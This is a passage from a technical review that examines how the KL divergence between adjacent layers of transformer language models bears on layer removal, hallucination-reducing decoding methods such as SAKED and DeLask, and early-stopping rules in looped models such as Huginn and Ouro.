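A T below 1 means that the layer made the prediction sharper, and a T above 1 that it made it flatter. At the best T, the average of z_l is the same under q_T and p_{l+1}. The log-ratio of q_T and p_l depends on the token only through z_l, so its average is the same under both as well, and this splits the divergence exactly:

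KL(p_{l+1} ‖ p_l) = KL(q_T ‖ p_l) + KL(p_{l+1} ‖ q_T)

On the right, KL(q_T ‖ p_l) is the part due to a change in confidence and KL(p_{l+1} ‖ q_T) is the remainder. Take an earlier layer that gives "Paris" 60%, "Rome" 30% and "Milan" 10%, and two possible next layers:

| | "Paris" 85%, "Rome" 12%, "Milan" 3% | "Paris" 25%, "Rome" 70%, "Milan" 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best temperature | 0.43 | 1.98 |
| Adjacent-layer KL | 0.150 nats | 0.340 nats |
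| Due to confidence | 0.135 nats | 0.049 nats |
| Remainder | 0.015 nats | 0.291 nats |

Confidence accounts for 90% of the divergence when "Paris" keeps its lead, but only 14% when "Rome" overtakes it. For the doubled logits in the section on confidence, the remainder would be zero. (If the later layer favours tokens that the earlier one ranked low, the best T can grow without limit, and the two parts no longer add up exactly.)

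For small changes, the share due to confidence is the squared correlation between the earlier logits and the changes δ, with each token weighted by its probability. With only two plausible tokens, the correlation is always perfect, so the method cannot distinguish a layer that adds new evidence for the leading token from one that only sharpens the prediction. With three tokens of similar probability, the method would attribute on average half the KL of a random change to confidence, and with eleven, a tenth. The remainder is therefore most informative at positions with several plausible tokens.

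The result also depends on whether one fits a separate T at every position or a single T for the whole layer. A single T captures a general increase in sharpness, such as a longer state vector would cause in a lens without normalisation, and leaves anything specific to a position in the remainder. Separate temperatures capture both, but they also absorb more by chance. Reporting the remainder for both methods would show how much the choice matters. Neither method detects the effect of scale, because a small change in the state's direction makes both parts of the divergence small.

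### Deleting and swapping layers

Removing a layer is a more direct way to find out what it does. Lad and colleagues removed every layer, one at a time, from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and compared the resulting predictions with the originals. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy.

The first layer is an exception, since removing or swapping it left every model with very high-entropy predictions. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers often matters less than having both.

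Even when 95% of predictions stay the same, the other 5% matter in longer texts. If each prediction had an independent 5% chance of changing, only about 36% of 20-token passages would stay the same.

For the last layer, removal and adjacent-layer KL are the same measurement. Without layer L, the model would decode h_{L−1}, so its output would be p_{L−1}, and KL(p_L ‖ p_{L−1}) is exactly how much the output changes. The equality breaks down for earlier layers because the layers that follow respond to the change. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) proves that a small change δ to the residual stream changes the output by

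KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

where the matrix F measures how sensitive the output is to each direction, including everything the later layers do with it. Adjacent-layer KL follows the same formula for small steps, but with an F calculated as if no layers came afterwards. The two matrices can differ greatly in the middle of a network, and they become equal at the end.

Csordás and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models (a later version of the paper adds OLMo 2). They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the additions of all later layers changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changed these additions much less than skipping one in the first half. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens hardly affected the predictions for later tokens. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction at the current position and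 doesn't compute results that other positions reuse.

These layers still matter, since skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first. Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, which may overstate a layer's typical importance. Most of their tests used only ten school mathematics problems. Qwen 3 32B behaved differently. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40.

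Linear maps trained from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B model fit best between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more, smaller steps, which would lower the KL divergence between its adjacent layers.

### Does a low value identify layers one can remove?

Researchers who remove layers from models have mostly used measures other than the KL divergence between adjacent layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) looked for the block of n layers that changes the direction of the hidden state least, removed it, and fine-tuned the model a little to repair it. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions stayed nearly level until they had removed about half of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B and 20% in Qwen models, and then fell abruptly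 to chance level.

The least important blocks were usually deep ones, but almost never included the last layer. Removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything, worked nearly as well after fine-tuning. A measure that favours late layers can therefore look successful merely because fine-tuning compensates more easily for their removal. Adjacent-layer KL would have to beat this simple rule to be useful for choosing which layers to remove.

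Exam questions also understate the damage from removing layers. When Gromov and colleagues tested the shortened Llama-2-70B on school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, accuracy dropped as soon as they removed any layers. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) reports that a Nemotron-H model with 8 billion parameters kept most of its factual knowledge after the removal of 4 to 26 layers and retraining on 126 billion tokens, but became considerably worse at mathematics and programming.

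*Minitron-SSM* chose which layers to remove using the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the model without a given layer. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) likewise picks the block whose removal changes the output least. Both measures include how later layers respond to the removal, which adjacent-layer KL does not. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) compares several criteria, including weight size, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, and the loss of predictive accuracy after removal, but not adjacent-layer KL.

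The earlier examples suggest that a low KL does not show that a layer is dispensable. LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions became less coherent without a run of layers that had almost no divergence, and logit-lens KL failed to predict which components of hybrid models were dispensable. Layers that each contribute little can also matter together. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. Each of these layers could have a low KL, but removing several would still make the model worse.

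A high value does not make a layer indispensable either. If the last layer's KL is entirely due to sharpening, removing the layer and dividing the logits by a temperature fitted separately at each position would restore the output exactly. Even without this correction, the top token would stay the same.

A direct test would compute each layer's average adjacent-layer KL on one set of texts, then remove the layers one at a time and measure the KL between the original and new outputs on another set. It should exclude the last layer, where the two KL values are equal by definition, and compare the resulting ranking of layers with rankings based on cosine similarity and on depth alone. It should also include mathematics problems, since a shortened model can still do well on exam questions after losing much of its ability to calculate.

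## Using changes between layers to detect errors and stop computation

Researchers use changes between predictions from neighbouring layers in two ways. Some treat a large change as a warning that the model is about to make something up, and correct its output accordingly. Others stop computing when the change is very small. The second use is less demanding because the measure only has to predict whether more computation would change the output, not whether the output is true.

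### Contrasting a stable layer with an unstable one

SAKED, the decoding method of Li and colleagues, uses their cross-layer score (1 − JSD between neighbouring layers) to choose between layers. For every new token, it takes four steps:

1. It gives each of five candidate layers the cross-layer score and two attention scores: one is high if the layer's attention heads focus on the same parts of the image, and the other if the layer focuses on the same parts as it did for the previous token.
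2. It adds up the three scores, with equal weights by default, and selects the layers with the highest and lowest sums, l⁺ and l⁻.
3. It contrasts their logits: p_contrast = softmax( (1 + α) z_{l⁺} − α z_{l⁻} ).
4. It adds a multiple of p_contrast to the model's own output distribution and chooses among the 20 tokens that the model itself ranked highest.

The contrast raises the logits of tokens that score higher in the stable layer than in the unstable one. With α = 0.4, the value used for LLaVA-1.5, a token with a logit of 10 in the stable layer and 8 in the unstable one gets a final logit of 10.8, while a token with 10 in both stays at 10.

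Li and colleagues tested this on 500 pictures with CHAIR, a benchmark that compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those in the picture. On average across five models, SAKED lowered the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 11.0% to 9.7%, and the share of captions with at least one such object from 42.8% to 35.0%, compared with always taking the most probable token.

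For four of the models they also ran SAKED without the cross-layer score. Each cell gives the percentage of invented objects, then the percentage of captions that contain one:

| Model | Most probable token | SAKED | SAKED without the cross-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.1 / 49.2 | 11.0 / 38.0 | 12.1 / 41.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 13.3 / 48.4 | 14.0 / 42.2 | 17.5 / 48.4 |
| InternVL3 | 7.8 / 31.6 | 7.5 / 30.4 | 8.3 / 32.4 |
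| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.8 / 40.0 | 7.6 / 32.2 | 7.5 / 32.4 |
| Average | 11.3 / 42.3 | 10.0 / 35.7 | 11.4 / 38.6 |

Without the cross-layer score, SAKED loses its average advantage in avoiding invented objects. But InstructBLIP alone accounts for two thirds of that loss and just over half of the loss per caption. In Qwen2.5-VL, the score makes practically no difference (0.2 points, or one caption out of 500).

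InstructBLIP is also an odd case to rely on, because even the full method makes it invent a larger share of objects than ordinary decoding does. For this model, the cross-layer score mostly limits damage that the rest of SAKED causes. Quite different changes also hurt its results just as much. Halving the weight of the token-to-token attention score gives 17.7% invented objects, and adding a larger multiple of the contrast gives 17.9%. For LLaVA-1.5, the main comparison lists 11.6% for the full method instead of 11.0%, which would halve the effect of removing the score.

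The ablation is evidence that the cross-layer score helps to choose between five nearby layers, but not that a high JSD identifies an invented word. SAKED only compares layers at the same token, and it applies its correction at every token, whether or not the caption is going wrong. Testing detection would require comparing the JSD at many real and invented objects, but Li and colleagues illustrate the link between JSD and invented words with a single word, "people".

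The choice of candidate layers matters at least as much as the score. For LLaVA-1.5, layers 26–30 worked best. With layers 20–24, the share of invented objects rose to 17.6%, well above ordinary decoding. The share of captions with an invented object can also fall simply because captions get shorter. In one published example, SAKED's caption has three sentences, while the one from ordinary decoding has five.

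### Steps in opposite directions

Adjacent-layer KL doesn't measure the direction of a change. If the probability of "Rome" rises from 50% to 70% to 90% over three layers, with "Paris" taking the rest, the KL values are 0.08 and 0.12 nats. If it rises from 50% to 70% and then falls back to 50%, they are 0.08 and 0.09 nats.

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, use the direction instead of the size. Their method, DeLask, takes the difference between neighbouring decoded distributions and the cosine between successive differences:

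d_l = p_l − p_{l−1}

c_l = (d_l · d_{l−1}) / ( |d_l| |d_{l−1}| )

In the example, c is +1 when "Rome" keeps rising and −1 when it falls back. DeLask treats a value below −0.15 as a sign that the layer is introducing an error. It doesn't remove the layer but mixes its output with the state before it:

h_l ← a h_l + (1 − a) h_{l−1}, where a = 1/(1 + e^{−βc_l})

The formula is meant to weaken a layer more when the reversal is sharper. But with β = 0.01, the best value found, sharpness makes little difference, because a stays between 0.497 and 0.5 for every c below the threshold. In effect, DeLask halves what a flagged layer added to the residual stream.

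The gains are small. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Llama-3-8B improved from 39.7% to 41.7%. On trivia questions it went from 71.6% to 72.7%, on school mathematics from 54.9% to 55.4% and on MMLU from 65.3% to 65.4%. The threshold of −0.15 was the best of five on TruthfulQA itself, where the others gave between 39.9% and 40.9%, so part of the gain there probably comes from choosing it on the test questions. (The table for this comparison lists the unmodified model at 27.72%, presumably a slip for 39.72%.)

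DeLask works only when applied from about the middle of the network onward. When it started at layer 4 instead of 16, accuracy on school mathematics fell to 37.2%. One would expect this if the distributions decoded from early layers aren't yet predictions.

The cosine has two other problems in the later layers. It ignores the size of the changes, so it is also −1 when the probability of "Rome" goes from 50.0% to 50.1% and back, although the KL of each step is 0.000002 nats. The more serious problem is that a reversal can be correct. In Rana's experiments, the late fall in a forbidden word's probability was such a correction, and DeLask could undo it.

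### Stable but wrong

Both methods treat instability as suspicious, which can't help with errors that the model makes without any hesitation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, provide a striking case, though they measured stability across different versions of a question rather than across layers. They paraphrased, reformatted and translated questions or added context, and measured how far the hidden state just before the answer moved. They divided this by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind, averaged the result d over the last quarter of the layers, and computed

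stability = 1/(1 + d)

A value of 1 means the state didn't move, and a value of 0.5 means it moved as far as the typical distance to another question's state. The calculation doesn't consider whether the answer is right.

A model that is nearly always wrong can look more stable than one that is usually right. Gemma-3-1B answered 2.2% of the mathematics questions correctly and had a stability of 0.684, while Qwen2.5-32B answered 75.6% correctly and had a stability of 0.565. The difference partly reflects the model family, since all four Gemma models have high values on these questions. The averages also don't prove that Gemma-3-1B gave the same wrong answer each time.

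Within a single model, stability was related to accuracy. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in their original wording, Shi and colleagues found that its accuracy on other versions was 83.8% for the more stable questions and 66.3% for the less stable ones. Stability may therefore help rank one model's answers by how far to trust them, but no stability value guarantees that an answer is right. The same caution applies to stability across layers, because wrong answers correlated only weakly with late commitment.

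### From patience to KL

A stopping rule can save computation even when the model is confidently wrong. If a model asked for the capital of Australia would answer "Sydney" after 20 layers and still answer "Sydney" after 32, the last twelve layers take time to run without changing the answer.

The current rules developed from patience-based early exit (PABEE), from 2020. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026), PABEE puts a classifier on every layer of an encoder, a model that reads a text to classify it, and stops once consecutive classifiers have agreed for a set number of layers. PABEE compares only the chosen answers, so "Rome" at 51% and "Rome" at 99% count as agreement.

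For classification, it is enough to check whether the top prediction stays the same between layers. When a language model generates text, it usually samples the next token from the whole distribution, so KL divergence is the better signal because it also reacts to growing confidence. If the model always picks the top token, KL is stricter than necessary.

### Why loops suit the comparison better than layers

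KL has become a common stopping signal in looped transformers. The best-known example is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. According to *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), it has two layers at the start, a core of four layers that it runs 32 times, and two layers at the end, so a token passes through 132 layers of which only eight are different. Let e be the output of the first two layers and h_r the state after r runs of the core. Then

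h_{r+1} = F(h_r, e)

p_r = output(h_r)

where F is the core and "output" stands for the last two layers and the unembedding.

Huginn needs no lens for its intermediate predictions, for the same reason as Logan's looped models. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Huginn's training draws the number of runs at random and scores the prediction after the last one. The output layers therefore had to learn to decode states after many different numbers of runs, so the KL between p_8 and p_9 compares two outputs the model could give.

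Repeating the same weights also makes an unchanged state a better reason to stop. If one run of the core leaves the state exactly unchanged, every later run will too, because it has the same input and the same weights. In an ordinary stack, layer 14 can still change the state after layer 13 has left it unchanged, because layer 14 has its own weights.

This argument is about states, but KL compares predictions. Two different states can produce the same prediction, so a prediction can stay the same after one run and change after the next. Huginn's training also doesn't require the state to settle. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, found that the states for many tokens converge to a point, while others orbit or keep drifting in one direction.

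Stable predictions can mean that a model isn't benefiting from extra computation. In an early training run, Huginn learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were equally good after one pass through the core and after 32. The KL between its successive predictions must have been close to zero for every token. A stopping rule would have worked perfectly on that version, but only because repeating the core didn't improve the predictions.

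### Huginn's threshold

The finished model stops when the KL between successive steps falls below 0.0005 nats and moves on to the next token. It was not specially trained for early stopping. Later tokens may have to attend to an earlier token at a depth it never reached, so they use its deepest available state. This works because the same weights produced all these states.

When answering MMLU questions in a chat format, the model used about 3.5 more steps per token on average for moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. With 32 steps, it scores only 31% on the multiple-choice version of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Many of its fast predictions may therefore belong to wrong answers, so the lower step count doesn't show that the mathematics is easy for the model.

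On MT-Bench, which grades conversations, the score was 5.63 without early stopping and 5.56 with it. That is a small loss, and the paper calls the test preliminary. But the fair comparison is with a smaller fixed number of steps, which needs no rule at all. The figures that Le and colleagues collected from the Huginn paper show how strong this alternative is:

| Steps | Accuracy on HellaSwag | Tokens per second |
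|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.5% | 726 |
| 16 | 64.7% | 380 |
| 32 | 65.2% | 201 |

On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, always stopping Huginn after 16 steps lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. It also nearly doubles the speed, which was measured in a separate test. A KL-based stopping rule is useful only if it improves on this fixed limit. It can help more on tasks such as school mathematics, where Huginn continues to benefit from additional steps.

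### A second-order rule

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, propose stopping without decoding anything. They trained a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in which layer 4, layers 5–6 and layer 7 each form a loop. Let Δ_k = h_{k+1} − h_k be the step that run k makes. They compared three rules:

- step length: stop when |Δ_k| is below a threshold
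- KL: stop when KL(p_k ‖ p_{k−1}) is below a threshold
- acceleration: stop when |Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}| is below a threshold twice in a row

Steps became short within five to ten runs, and the cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65. The state therefore moves in a spiral rather than straight towards a target. The steps may stop shrinking while their direction still changes, which is why the authors watch the change from one step to the next.

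Loosening the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the acceleration rule's time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and hardly changed prediction quality. The KL rule also preserved quality but remained slower. The step-length rule was fast, but its prediction quality worsened at thresholds above 0.001 and dropped sharply at 0.01.

The geometry doesn't fully explain this advantage. If two consecutive steps both have length s and the cosine between them is c, then

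|Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}| = s √(2 − 2c)

When two consecutive steps have equal length and the cosine between them is 0.5 to 0.65, the length of their difference is 1.0 to 0.84 times the step length, so the acceleration rule and the step-length rule measure almost the same thing. Only the acceleration rule requires two hits in a row, which may account for much of the difference in quality.

The comparison with KL is also uneven, because 0.01 is a distance in one rule and a number of nats in the other. KL lost no quality at 0.01, so a looser threshold might have made it faster without reducing quality. The loops are also in the middle of the network, with five more layers after them. If the KL rule applies the unembedding directly to these states, it is again using the logit lens on a middle layer.

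### The rules compared

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, timed several stopping rules on a small model that does arithmetic modulo 23 in up to six loops. They trained the model to give a good answer after every loop, and it was 100.0% accurate with all six.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average loops | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 100.0% | 1.26 | 1.36× |
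| KL between loops | 99.9% | 2.32 | 1.11× |
| Distance the state moved | 99.5% | 5.80 | 0.90× |

A rule based on KL divergence can't stop computation until after the second loop, because it compares two predictions, whereas a confidence rule can stop after the first. This is a large disadvantage when most answers are ready after one loop, but it matters less in a model that needs many loops.

Ouro is a larger looped model, with four loops and a trained gate that estimates when to stop. Pagadala compared ten ways of stopping the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro on 4,750 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. For the KL rule, Pagadala compared the probabilities of the answer options rather than of the whole vocabulary, and made one stopping decision per question. For each benchmark, Pagadala used other questions to choose the settings that saved the most loops while losing at most one percentage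 point of accuracy, with a statistical margin.

| Rule | Share of loops saved |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained to predict whether the answer will still change | 23.9% |
| KL between loops | 23.8% |
| Ouro's own gate | 18.6% |
| Entropy of the answer options | 17.9% |
| Cosine between hidden states | 17.4% |
| Probability of the top answer | 17.1% |
| Lead of the top answer | 17.0% |
| Change in the option scores | 16.2% |
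| Distance the state moved | 14.9% |
| Same number of loops for every question | 8.3% |

No rule lost more than one point on any of the three benchmarks. KL, which needs no training, matched a classifier with nine inputs, although the study was not designed to prove the two equivalent. KL's lead over the gate is less certain, because in cross-validation on the development questions KL had saved 20.7% and the gate 20.4%.

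Part of KL's saving also comes from a cap. On two of the benchmarks the selected rule never ran the fourth loop, which by itself saves 25% there, whatever the KL. (Running three loops for every question met the accuracy requirement on only one of them.)

The selected thresholds were 0.00027, 0.0035 and 0.037 nats, so the largest was more than 130 times the smallest. We therefore cannot assume that Huginn's threshold of 0.0005 will work for another model, or even for another task on the same model.

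Popescu and colleagues had also tested Ouro, in two sizes and on six benchmarks. Among the untrained rules, the cosine between hidden states was best in seven of the twelve combinations, and KL was best in none. The studies' results may differ because they chose thresholds differently. Pagadala found that this choice alone can reverse a ranking. With a looser accuracy requirement, Ouro's gate saved 35.9% and the trained classifier 33.7%, but both lost more than one point on most of the benchmarks.

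### What each check costs

These savings are measured in loops and don't include the time spent computing KL. To compute KL over a full vocabulary, the model must decode a distribution after every step. In a model like Pappone and colleagues' with GPT-2's vocabulary, the unembedding takes 768 × 50,257, or about 39 million, multiplications per token. One of its layers takes about 7 million, excluding attention between positions. Checking a one-layer loop therefore takes more than five times as much computation as running it once more.

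Checking takes less computation relative to a step in a wide model with a larger core. Huginn's vectors have 5,280 numbers. With layers of standard proportions and a vocabulary of 65,000, one run of its four-layer core takes roughly 1.3 billion multiplications, and the unembedding takes 0.34 billion. But the two output layers also have to run before each comparison, so a check takes about three quarters as much computation as another step. Checking only every fourth step would reduce this but could add up to three unnecessary steps.

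Comparing answer options avoids most of the computation. In Pagadala's measurements, scoring the options took 1% to 4% as long as one loop. This method works only when the possible answers are known in advance.

Skipping a loop wouldn't always save time, even if the check itself took none. Ouro's released software runs all four loops before selecting a prediction, so its gate saves no computation. When a server handles many texts at once, a token that stops early may leave its place idle until the others finish. Le and colleagues cite an experiment that refilled such places or regrouped the work, and reached 1.30 to 1.37 times the normal throughput on Huginn. The experiment replayed recorded stopping decisions, so these figures exclude the time needed to make them.

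### Stopping on a plateau

A low KL may also come before a large change in the prediction. Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.01% and every step doubles its odds. The KL is about 0.00004 nats at the first comparison and stays below 0.0005 for four steps in a row. Huginn's rule would stop immediately, although "Rome" would reach 93% after 17 steps. Requiring two or three low values in a row wouldn't prevent this early stop.

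The acceleration rule can fail in the same case. If the state moves by the same vector at every step, the difference between consecutive steps is zero, and the rule stops computation while the state is still progressing steadily. This could happen with Huginn's drifting states if their speed were constant. The step-length rule would continue in that case, but it might never stop on a circular orbit, even if the circling had no effect on the prediction.

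In the example, the KL rises at each step, from 0.00004 to 0.00008, 0.00015 and then 0.00031. A rule that also required the KL to be falling would not stop the computation here. This requirement is a reasonable safeguard against stopping too early when a prediction starts out changing slowly, but not when it settles for a while and then changes, as some tokens' predictions did in LLaVA-1.5's late layers.

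Stopping early is riskier on unfamiliar questions. Pagadala applied the trained classifier to Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, with a threshold chosen on other benchmarks. The classifier stopped computation after the second loop on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points, from 43.3% to 40.1%. Ouro's gate lost no accuracy on the same set but saved only 2.8% of the loops. Before relying on a stopping rule for a new kind of text, one can run a sample at full depth and count how often the answer changes after the point where the rule would have stopped.
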